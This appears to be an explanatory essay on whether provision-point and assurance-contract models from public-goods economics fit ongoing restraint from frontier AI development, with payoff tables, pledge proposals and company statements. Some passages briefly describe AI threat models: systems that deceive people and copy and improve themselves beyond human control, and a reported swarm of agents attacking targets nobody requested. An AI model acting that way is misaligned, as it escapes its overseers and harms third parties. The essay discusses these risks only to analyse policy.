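# Do provision-point models fit ongoing restraint from dangerous AI development?

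## What a provision point is, and what restraint from frontier AI asks for

A threshold public good is open to everyone, but a group gets it only if contributions reach a set level, called the provision point. *Uniform Price Mechanisms for Threshold Public Goods Provision* (Li, Anderson and Swallow, 2012) gives bridges, parks and schools as the standard examples. A group that raises only half the price of a bridge can't build it, and once a bridge is built, people who paid nothing can cross it too. Economists study such goods to find out when people will pay for them voluntarily.

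The same reasoning appears in some proposals for limiting AI development, under which companies or states would stop if enough others did, much as a town's residents might pledge money towards a bridge. But a developer that stops has to keep holding back, it can start again whenever it likes, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it has. How much of the economics of funding bridges still applies is an open question, and the answer depends on the details of the model and on what AI developers would have to do to show restraint.

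### Refunds and assurance contracts

People may hold back from contributing for two different reasons, which Tabarrok (1998) separates with a story about a flood in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. A town needs a dike six feet high, and a lower one holds back nothing. A resident who works on it alone loses effort worth 100, one who works alongside the others gains 900, and one who stays at home while the others build gains 950. If nobody works, everyone gets zero. Staying at home is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, but the reason changes. If the others stay at home, there is nobody to free ride on, and the resident just doesn't want to waste effort on a dike that will fail. If the others work, the resident wants to be protected from the flood without helping to build the dike.

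The mayor can deal with the first worry by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. Nobody then wastes any effort, so the loss of 100 becomes zero. Residents are still tempted to free ride, which yields 950 rather than the 900 from joining, unless the mayor makes the work conditional on every resident joining. A single refusal then means no dike, so nobody can get 950 by free riding, and each resident does best by joining if the others do.

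An arrangement like the mayor's is an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it. When the contribution is money, the protection is a refund if the group misses the provision point. Tabarrok traces the two-part diagnosis to a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, worked out the formal theory using a game in which each person makes a fixed contribution or none, and the good is provided if enough people contribute. Both with and without refunds, they found an equilibrium in which the efficient number of people contribute. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single person could gain by switching. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let people give any amount towards a streetlight, with a refund if the total fell short. Later authors,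 including Barbieri and Malueg (2009) in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, call the version with refunds the subscription game and the version without them the contribution game.

### One payment by five developers

Suppose five AI developers could set up a shared testing laboratory for 20. Each must pay 4, each gains 10 from the laboratory, and it goes ahead only if all five pay. If any of them fails to pay, the organiser returns whatever the others put in. For any one developer the results are these:

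| | All four others pay | At least one other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 (payment returned) |
| Do not pay | 0 | 0 |

Paying never leaves the developer worse off than not paying, and in one case it leaves the developer 6 better off. Each developer is also pivotal, meaning that if it alone withdrew, there would be no laboratory. Free riding is therefore impossible. Tabarrok points out that for a pivotal person, a public good is in effect a private one, because they must pay to have it.

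Without the refund, a developer that contributes while another holds out loses 4, so contributing makes sense only if the chance that all four others contribute is above 40 per cent. If the four decide independently, each has to be about 80 per cent likely to contribute. With the refund, contributing makes sense if there is any chance that all four others will.

And yet "nobody pays" is still an equilibrium. If the other four keep their money, the fifth gets zero by paying and zero by not paying, so it has no reason to change. The same holds whenever two or more developers hold out. Of the 32 possible combinations of choices, 27 are equilibria, and only one of those produces a laboratory. Without the refund just two would remain, all pay and none pay, since anyone who had paid towards a failure would rather have kept the 4. Palfrey and Rosenthal establish the general point for games of this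 kind: every pure-strategy equilibrium of the game without a refund is also one with it, and the refund can add more. Tabarrok puts the number for 25 people at over 33 million. (His count includes the cases in which exactly one person holds out. That looks like a slip, since the holdout would gain by joining, but taking those cases away hardly changes the total.)

In theory, most of these failures are fragile. Bagnoli and Lipman first rule out any choice that another choice matches or beats in every situation, then keep only the equilibria that survive small mistakes by the other players. In their streetlight game, whenever the light is worth more to the group than it costs, the group builds it in every remaining equilibrium. For the five developers, the first step is enough, because paying matches or beats not paying in every situation. The result assumes that everyone knows what the good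 is worth to everyone else, which Bagnoli and Lipman call a very strong assumption. It also assumes that joining takes no effort. Tabarrok adds a small inconvenience to agreeing, such as the walk to the town hall. Someone who expects the others to stay away then loses by going, so if everyone expects this, everyone stays home.

Experiments support part of this. In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) ran 45 sessions at two Canadian universities, with ten students in each session. Most sessions ran for 25 periods and a few for 14. In every period, each student received 10 tokens and privately chose how many to put towards a group threshold of 25, 50 or 75 tokens. If the group reached the threshold, each student received a fixed reward. In some sessions but not others, students got their contributions back if the group fell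 short. The students could not talk to one another and saw only the group's total.

Two sessions with a threshold of 50 and a reward of 7.5 tokens show how giving differed with and without a refund. An equal share was 5 tokens, so success left each member only 2.5 ahead. Without a refund, the group gave an average of 39.0 tokens in the first five periods and 0.3 in the last five, and it never reached the threshold. With a refund, average giving rose from 45.5 to 49.2, and the group reached the threshold 7 times in 25. Across the experiment, Cadsby and Maynes estimate that the refund raised a group's contributions in the last five periods by 24.3 tokens at the threshold of 50 and by 60.2 at the threshold of 75. They found no significant effect at 25. The estimate for 75 rests on only seven sessions, but the gap is large. The three groups without refunds finished with averages between 2 and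 31 tokens, and the four with refunds between 66 and 76.

Still, 49.2 tokens is less than 50. When the reward was small, groups with a refund tended to stay just under the threshold, as students tried to get away with giving a little less than their share. The refund removed the fear of wasting money but didn't settle who should pay. Cadsby and Maynes also saw groups find a division that worked and then abandon it, presumably because some students hoped to push the others into giving more. Groups also often miss the exact total that the theory predicts. Li and colleagues report that in two earlier experiments with refunds, contributions matched the provision point exactly in 54 and 34 per cent of rounds.

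### Frontier AI and the wish to be able to stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A few companies build them, and the main input is compute, which means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) divides a frontier company's compute into three uses: serving customers, training stronger models, and research on making models safer. All three use the same chips.

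Restraint concerns the second use. It means continuing not to develop frontier AI beyond an agreed limit. A party is a company or state that has agreed to restraint. Depending on where the limit lies, a party could keep selling its existing models and continue safety research. A breach occurs when a party resumes the forbidden development, openly or in secret.

People usually want restraint because they fear losing control of AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on a possible moratorium, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every economically relevant domain. Such a system might deceive people, copy itself and improve itself beyond human intervention, all in pursuit of aims that people do not share. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties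 nobody yet knows. A pause removes the danger from training for as long as the pause lasts, and the danger from the model in use shrinks as safety research continues.

Nobody knows how large the danger is. Gan's baseline gives full-speed development a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as an illustration. Roussel and colleagues draw on surveys of researchers and assume 15 per cent for a state that races. Both numbers are inputs to models, and the gap between them reflects how little anyone has measured.

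Either number would make an option to stop attractive. Roussel and colleagues list several public calls for caution. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and over 30,000 people signed. Two months later the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and under control and the public firmly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, signed that call.

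The executives' signatures in 2023 did not commit any company to stop anything. A company may think the whole field should slow down and still see no point in slowing down alone. States face the same problem. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to the 2025 statement, arguing that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

### Two games and four payoffs

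That objection has a standard form in game theory. Take two parties, each of which either abstains or races. What a party gets depends on both choices:

| | The other abstains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | C (mutual restraint) | S (waiting while a rival advances) |
| Race | T (an unanswered breach) | R (a race) |

In a prisoner's dilemma the order is T > C > R > S. Each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, because T beats C and R beats S, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. In an assurance game C beats T, so each party wants to abstain if it expects the other to abstain, and to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each party believes the other will do.

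With building in place of abstaining, the dike's payoffs are T = 950, C = 900, R = 0 and S = −100. The mayor's first announcement raises S to equal R, and the second lowers T to equal R. The assurance contract turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by changing only these two payoffs.

Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. Gan assumes T > C > R > S for two leading AI powers, so that without monitoring each would advance. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that examines AI safety risks through classic games, models capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. Roussel and colleagues argue that the ordering isn't fixed. In their model, it depends on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the prize for winning, how far ahead the leader is, and how sure the two states are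 that superintelligence is possible. If the feared harm is small and neither state is ahead, racing is the only stable outcome. If the harm is greater, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. If it is greater still, each state pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present, though they see signs that it is growing.

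### What the model takes for granted

The dike and laboratory examples rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook because they are mostly true in those cases. Restraint from frontier AI has different requirements.

1. Each member contributes once. A party to restraint has to abstain in every period, and a year of abstention does nothing to cover the year after. The students in Cadsby and Maynes's experiment did contribute again and again, but each period brought them a fresh 10 tokens and a fresh chance of the reward, so a failed round did no lasting damage.

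2. The good then stays supplied. A bridge doesn't fall down when a contributor has second thoughts. Parties to restraint remain free to leave, and a departure can end the good for everyone. They also keep the means to resume. In Gan's model installed compute goes on doubling every six months during a pause, so a party that restarts has more of it than when it stopped.

3. Everyone knows the threshold. Engineers can price a bridge, but nobody can say with much confidence how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous, or how many developers would have to abstain. Uncertainty of this kind does harm even in the simple model. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, show that when contributors don't know the cost in advance, they often provide too little in every equilibrium. For some distributions of the cost, the slightest uncertainty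 is enough. Barbieri and Malueg let each person's valuation be private as well, and they too find the outcome inefficient when the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. The effect on contributions doesn't always run the same way, however. Barbieri and Malueg point to an earlier model by McBride in which more uncertainty about the threshold can raise them.

4. Payments are visible. A collector can count the money, and at the end of each period the students at least saw their group's total. A party to restraint contributes by not doing something, and it does so in data centres that are busy with customers and safety research on the same chips. The others need verification, meaning some way to check that it is still abstaining. Roussel and colleagues name the lack of verification mechanisms as a practical obstacle even where a moratorium would serve each state's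 interest. Openness has a price as well. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a state's security.

5. Refunds are complete. If the laboratory falls through, each developer has its 4 back and is exactly where it started. A party that abstains while a rival advances has spent time, and no organiser holds that time in an account. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. A leader that waits out those twelve months and then learns that the other side never stopped has lost its lead. In the terms of the worked example it ends below zero, by an amount that nobody could have fixed when it signed.

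## The view that a threshold pledge can bring about restraint

People who favour a threshold pledge think developers keep racing largely because each expects the others to carry on. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of frontier AI companies, describes the competitive pressure on every company not to slow down unilaterally. Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the 2023 pause letter failed to stop any company because none could be confident that the others would follow.

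If that is the problem, AI developers need something like the mayor's first announcement about the dike. A developer promises to stop once enough others have made the same promise. Until then, it continues as before, so signing can't leave it waiting while a rival advances.

Whether the developer then keeps its promise depends on whether it prefers mutual restraint (C) to a lead won by an unanswered breach (T). If it does, it is in an assurance game, and the only hard part is getting everyone to start together. The case for a threshold pledge rests mainly on this view. Others see a prisoner's dilemma, as in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game T is larger than C, so a developer would sign and then want to cheat.

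### A pledge for researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applies the idea to individual researchers. Its author suspects that many of them keep working on technology that worries them partly because they feel powerless to change its course alone. The plan runs as follows:

1. An organiser surveys employees of the frontier laboratories to learn whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what puts them off.
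2. If there is enough interest, a secure website collects pledges. Each signatory promises to walk away from work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of each laboratory sign. The author leaves both numbers open.
3. Signatories give their real names and prove where they work. The organiser keeps the names secret unless the pledge is triggered.
4. Meanwhile the website shows how many people have signed at each laboratory, without naming the laboratory. Signatories can see how close the trigger is and make plans.
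5. Once every laboratory reaches N, the organiser publishes the names and the signatories stop. They might take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

The provisional list has seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because each has to reach N separately, the total number of signatures doesn't matter. The author gives 27, 98 and 125 as sample tallies for three laboratories. If N were 100, those 250 signatures would trigger nothing, since one laboratory would be 73 short and another 2 short. The third would have 25 more than it needed, so none of its signatories would be pivotal. This makes the trigger hard to reach, but it also means that no laboratory loses its researchers while its rivals keep theirs. (A single N for all of them would still fall more heavily on a small laboratory than on a large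 one.)

Signatories have good but incomplete protection before the trigger. The author doubts that anyone can authenticate a work email address without some risk, so an employer might learn that someone had signed even if the pledge never took effect. That risk is a much bigger deterrent than Tabarrok's walk to the town hall. The public tallies could persuade people that others are signing, but they offer little protection after the trigger, when signatories might lose their income or jobs. Foreign researchers in the United States on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if dismissed, and researchers in China might attract their government's attention.

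Fixing a term of K months makes the pledge closer to paying for a bridge than open-ended restraint would be, because each person gives a set amount of time and is then free. But the author says little about what happens after the trigger. The plan includes no way to check that signatories have stopped, which would be hardest for those who still came to work. It also has no rule for what the others should do if people at one laboratory go back early, or for how the group would decide whether to go on after K months. Signatories could revoke a pledge if their circumstances changed, especially if they left the laboratory where they had signed, but this rule is more about who can pledge than about what happens when someone breaks a pledge. Publishing the names would put some pressure on people to keep their word.

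The author hopes that a walkout would slow the race for a while and push governments to act, but does not claim that it would produce lasting restraint. The pledge tallies might help persuade governments even if the pledge never reached its threshold. One reader replied that progress may depend more on computing resources than on researchers. The same reader estimated that the trailing laboratories were only two to five months behind, and argued that a year's pause would therefore fail unless they joined it. The author agreed that researchers' chance to have a major effect may be closing.

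### What the companies have offered

Among the companies, Anthropic has come closest to a conditional pledge. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped, and somebody would have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

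Unlike the researchers' pledge, Anthropic's condition concerns what the other developers do, and it would go on applying after they had signed. But "expect" is weaker than "promise", and the company didn't say how many developers would be enough. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that such a pledge "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. That is a fair description of any pledge that requires everyone to take part, though the same clause protects the signatory.

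Anthropic also gave a reason to doubt that the pledge would hold by itself. It wrote that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. So T may be very high, which is why the company emphasized verification so strongly.

A binding version might also be illegal in the United States. Felstead explains that when competitors agree to limit output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause has that form. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk. The risk rises with commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties, since these would also be evidence of an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, and a law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would remove most of the problem. In June,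 Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

The companies' later statements moved towards common limits on the pace of development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic unilaterally to admitting outside evaluators, but he left limits on the rate of progress to industry-wide coordination, some of which would need government support.

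On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could monitor AI well enough. He did not specify a first limit or a starting date, The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it. It asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Both are appeals for shared rules, and neither sets a number of signatures that would bring the rules into force.

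On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Undesirable" matters more here, because a threshold pledge can attract a developer that thinks a pause infeasible because the others won't join, but not one that would dislike the pause even if they did. Amodei's reasons were mixed. He said that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took the first reason to be about an American pause that China doesn't join. He asked Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties.

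### A model in which the pledge holds by itself

Some theorists think that states, at least, have good reason to answer yes. Roussel and colleagues build on work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who see the race as a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their view a race makes both war and loss of control more likely, so mutual restraint is the sound choice for a rational state. Roussel and colleagues set out to find when this would be true. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to pause or to race. Five quantities determine the result:

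- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability, with zero meaning parity.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the winner takes all, and at 0 a safe loser does as well as a safe winner.
- L is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. (Roussel and colleagues call it C, the letter already in use for mutual restraint.)
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is small, even a slight lead nearly settles who wins.
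- s is the level of safety, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which costs both states L.

When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only the frontrunner races, its chance rises to Q = P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)), where B = (1 − s)/σ is the boost from cutting corners.

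Suppose the laggard has paused. By racing, the frontrunner improves its odds, which is worth W(Q − P). It also takes on a risk. With probability Q(1 − s) it wins and loses control, and then it forfeits the prize of 1 and suffers L as well, so the expected cost is Q(1 − s)(1 + L). The frontrunner prefers to pause when the cost is at least as large as the gain, which works out as:

L ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

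Roussel and colleagues' main example has W = 1 and σ = 0.1. At parity, P is 0.5, B is 1.5 and Q is 0.82. Racing against a paused rival therefore gains a state 0.32 and loses it about 0.12 × (1 + L). The two are equal when L is about 1.59, so neither state wants to leave a mutual pause if losing control is more than roughly 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

The four payoffs at parity show how the game changes as L rises:

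| L | C | T | R | S | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and belongs to the "world" that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. The middle row is their Trust world, an assurance game, and the bottom row is Safe Harmony. In their fourth world, Subversion, only the laggard races. This world appears only when one state is well ahead.

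In the Trust world, a threshold pledge works as its supporters hope. Once both states have paused, a state that resumes sees its payoff fall from 0.50 to 0.33, even if its rival never finds out, so neither needs a threat of punishment to keep pausing. But each must first be confident that the other will pause, because being the only one to pause is the worst outcome. Pausing is the better choice if the rival is at least 48 per cent likely to pause at L = 3, or 79 per cent at L = 2. A pledge that binds both states or neither could supply that confidence.

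States would sign in the top row as well, since 0.50 is better than 0.28. But each could then gain another 0.07 by breaking the pledge while the other kept it. Signatures are therefore weak evidence of which game the signatories are in.

### Where the model is weakest

Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely to prevail when the two states are close to each other. Their formulas let one work out the values of L that lead to each result, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

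| Lead (Δ) | Both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both pause, or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | never | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | never | 2.79 to 4.31 | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | 1.35 to 3.56 | never | above 3.56 |

A pledge is harder to sustain with a small lead than at exact parity, because the laggard is less willing to pause. At parity, a mutual pause can hold from 1.59 upward. With a lead of only 0.1, the frontrunner would stay in a mutual pause at 0.39, but the laggard has more to gain by overtaking and wouldn't stay until 2.79. Below 2.79, both race. With a larger lead, the frontrunner can have reason to stop alone, but the laggard is even harder to bring in.

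The real race may also be close to parity. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Roussel and colleagues offer no rule for converting months into values of Δ, so it is unclear which row applies. The cost needed for a stable pause also depends on the other settings. At parity, reducing W to 0.7 lowers it from 1.59 to 0.81, and doubling σ lowers it to 0.76.

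Another difficulty is that a pause in the model looks more like slow and careful development than like restraint. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and the 0.50 in the tables is each state's chance of winning safely. If a paused state really stood still, a lone racer would be certain to win. The cost needed to deter it would then rise to 2.33, even if mutual restraint were still worth 0.50. A state that cares mainly about winning might value restraint at much less than 0.50.

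A model with a single choice also leaves out time, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that in a longer game, pausing would be rational only until a state had less to gain from further safety work than from getting ahead of its rival. Their formula shows how that might happen. Suppose both states put L at 2 and pause, and safety research then goes so well that racing carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 15. The minimum L needed for a stable pause at parity rises from 1.59 to 2.93. A lone racer now gets 0.53 instead of 0.45, which is more than the 0.50 from staying in the pause. The success of the pause has therefore given each state a reason to leave, even though both signed sincerely.

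Secrecy makes this worse, even though a state in the Trust world doesn't want to cheat. In the model, both states have the same L and each knows the other's. In practice, a government that puts L at 3 can't tell whether a rival puts it at 1, and such a rival would sign the pledge and then break it. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about L to future work. A state also needs the 48 or 79 per cent confidence for as long as the pause lasts, not just on the day it signs, and a published list of signatories gives it no new information after the first day.

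### Whether people see the danger as growing

Supporters can answer that most of these problems shrink as L rises, and that L is rising. The choice depends on how bad decision-makers believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is strengthening, citing polls and government action as well as the public letters. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. By October 2025, 64 per cent of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's polling opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

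Governments also acted. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government. The following month 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

This is decent evidence that worry is widespread, but weaker evidence that it is growing, because the polls asked different questions and two of the three date from the same year. Governments also sacrifice far less by signing declarations and setting up testing institutes than they would by giving up a lead. Nobody has measured L on the model's scale, so we can't tell from polls whether it has passed 1.59 or 2.79. Government opinion can also move the other way. The Straits Times notes that President Trump has opposed broad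 restrictions on AI development.

Events after the paper appeared give the reply better support. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but by September 2026 he was convinced that companies must slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

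Even so, he did not conclude that companies should stop. In the model's terms, he had raised his estimate of L while still believing that careful developers can keep the chance of catastrophe small. As the 5 per cent example shows, a small chance of catastrophe makes a mutual pause harder to maintain. Such a person won't sign a pledge to stop just because he grows more alarmed about how bad the outcome might be, unless he also becomes less confident that he can avoid it.

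In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, without waiting for a threshold. The pause is meant partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would be followed by hard bargaining over an international slowdown. Development would resume, slowly, only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race. Lifland would accept the disadvantage of going first, which a threshold pledge is meant to remove, in order to change what China expects. That could be enough to bring China in if the situation is an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would believe the signal and race anyway.

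## The view that restraint is a repeated dilemma which no threshold settles

Even if enough developers sign a threshold pledge and stop, reaching the threshold doesn't change what any of them could gain by resuming later. Critics of the threshold model think this is the main difficulty.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, shows that a treaty can reach its number and still not deliver the good. It could take effect only if enough countries ratified it, and once the United States had declined, it needed Russia. Russia ratified, and the treaty passed its threshold. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), counts that as a success of a kind. He still expected the treaty to make no material difference to the atmosphere, because the United States was missing and the members had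 virtually no incentive to comply. (Emissions fall by degrees, so Kyoto was never an all-or-nothing good like a bridge.)

### Barrett's category of mutual restraint

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods by what states have to do to supply them. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reprints his classification. In shortened form it runs:

| Type of good | Supply depends on | Do states need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
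|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one state or group | Yes, if they supply it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest effort by any state | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all states | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | No | Yes |
| Coordination | States doing the same thing | No | No, but participation must pass a threshold |

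Barrett's examples of mutual restraint are the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, and bans on nuclear testing and on some biotechnology research. He gives the category a separate chapter, "Agreeing What States Ought Not to Do", after the chapter on who should pay for global public goods. The separation makes sense because an organiser of restraint has no money to collect, and so has no target sum and nothing to refund if the plan fails. The remaining problem is to keep states from doing something that each may want to do.

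Coordination is the only case in the table with a threshold. Once enough countries have adopted a technical standard, the others want it too, so nobody has to force them. A threshold would be enough if restraint worked the same way, but Barrett had already explained in his 2006 chapter why he thinks it often doesn't. Every country may be better off if all of them ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, yet each may most prefer that the others ban them while it keeps using some. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma and says that enforcement is the greatest challenge in overcoming it.

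Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, thinks Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far by including bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, on which many people have no opinion. For Anomaly, a public good must be something people actually want, whatever a moral theory says they ought to want. Similarly, an AI developer that thinks a pause undesirable, as Amodei does, isn't free riding when it continues development. The prisoner's dilemma argument applies only to parties that prefer mutual restraint to a race.

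### Five developers who choose again every period

The five developers who considered sharing a laboratory can illustrate the problem if they are instead deciding whether to abstain from dangerous development. When all five abstain, each gains 10 a period from safety and loses 4 in progress, for a net payoff of 6. A developer that secretly resumes still benefits from the safety the other four provide but avoids the loss of 4, so it gets 10 a period until the others find out. All five then race permanently, and each gets 0 a period.

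Whether this is tempting depends on how much a developer values future payoffs. Its discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 6 in the next period is worth 5.4 today. A low δ can come from impatience or from a belief that the arrangement will soon collapse anyway.

Abstaining for ever is worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² and so on, which adds up to 6/(1 − δ). If the others find a breach after one period, the breacher gets 10 once and nothing afterwards. Abstaining therefore pays when

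6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 0.4.

*Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game* (İriş, 2025) gives the general formula for the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation. In terms of the payoffs, it is (T − C)/(T − R), which here is (10 − 6)/(10 − 0), or 0.4.

The condition is harder to meet when discovery takes longer. A breach that lasts k periods brings in 10(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ), so abstaining pays only if δᵏ is at least 0.4. With δ at 0.9, abstaining for ever is worth 60, while a breach is worth 57.0 if the others find it after 8 periods and 61.3 if they find it after 9. A developer with these payoffs would therefore break its word only if it expected discovery to take at least 9 periods.

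Inspectors may not work to a timetable, so suppose instead that they find a breach with probability q in each period. The breach is then worth V, where V = 10 + δ(1 − q)V, and hence

V = 10/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

With δ at 0.9, V stays at or below 60 if q is at least about 7.4 per cent. This requirement is surprisingly lenient, because at 7.4 per cent a breach would last 13.5 periods on average, well beyond the 9 that made cheating worthwhile before. Uncertain discovery deters cheating more than the average delay suggests because some breaches are discovered early, and the gains from those discovered late are heavily discounted.

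Nobody has measured payoffs like these, and the results are sensitive to them. If a secret breach yields 20 a period instead of 10, the others have to detect it within 3 periods, or have about a 26 per cent chance of detecting it in each period. Anthropic has said that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, which suggests the higher figure. The results also depend on the length of a period. A discount factor of 0.9 a quarter is only 0.66 a year, which would be very heavy discounting for a government but perhaps not for a company that has to keep raising money.

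### Why a breach might pay at all

The payoff of 10 assumes that one breach does not immediately bring on the danger. If it did, the breacher would destroy the safety it hoped to enjoy and get 0. Each developer would then choose between 6 for abstaining and 0 for resuming, just as in the laboratory example when the other four pay. All five would be pivotal without inspectors or threats, and the provision-point model would fit.

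Barrett makes the same distinction for disease eradication. Suppose every country but one has eliminated a disease. Eradication only requires coordination if the last country gains by eliminating it too, but it is a prisoner's dilemma if that country would still rather not. He thinks coordination should have been enough for smallpox, apart from help for poor countries, because the last country to finish could stop vaccinating forever. About $100 million of outside aid went into a campaign that saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Parties to restraint, unlike countries eliminating smallpox, never finish.

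A breach by one AI developer probably adds some danger without causing instant disaster. Suppose each period of secret development has some chance of setting off a catastrophe, after which everyone's payoff is 0 for ever. With δ at 0.9, a chance of 6.25 per cent a period is enough to make a breach unattractive, even to a developer that is certain nobody will catch it. But the developer will act on its own estimate of that chance, which will be lower if it trusts its safety work. So people who see an assurance game and people who see a prisoner's dilemma disagree partly about how much danger one more training run by one developer adds.

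### How a threat makes each party pivotal again

If the danger doesn't deter a breach, the other parties have to. The usual method is a trigger strategy, under which each party abstains as long as the others do and resumes once it finds a breach. Barrett illustrates it with pollution of the Great Lakes, which he treats as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and Canada. He imagines an agreement that takes effect only if both countries ratify it and that binds each only as long as the other complies.

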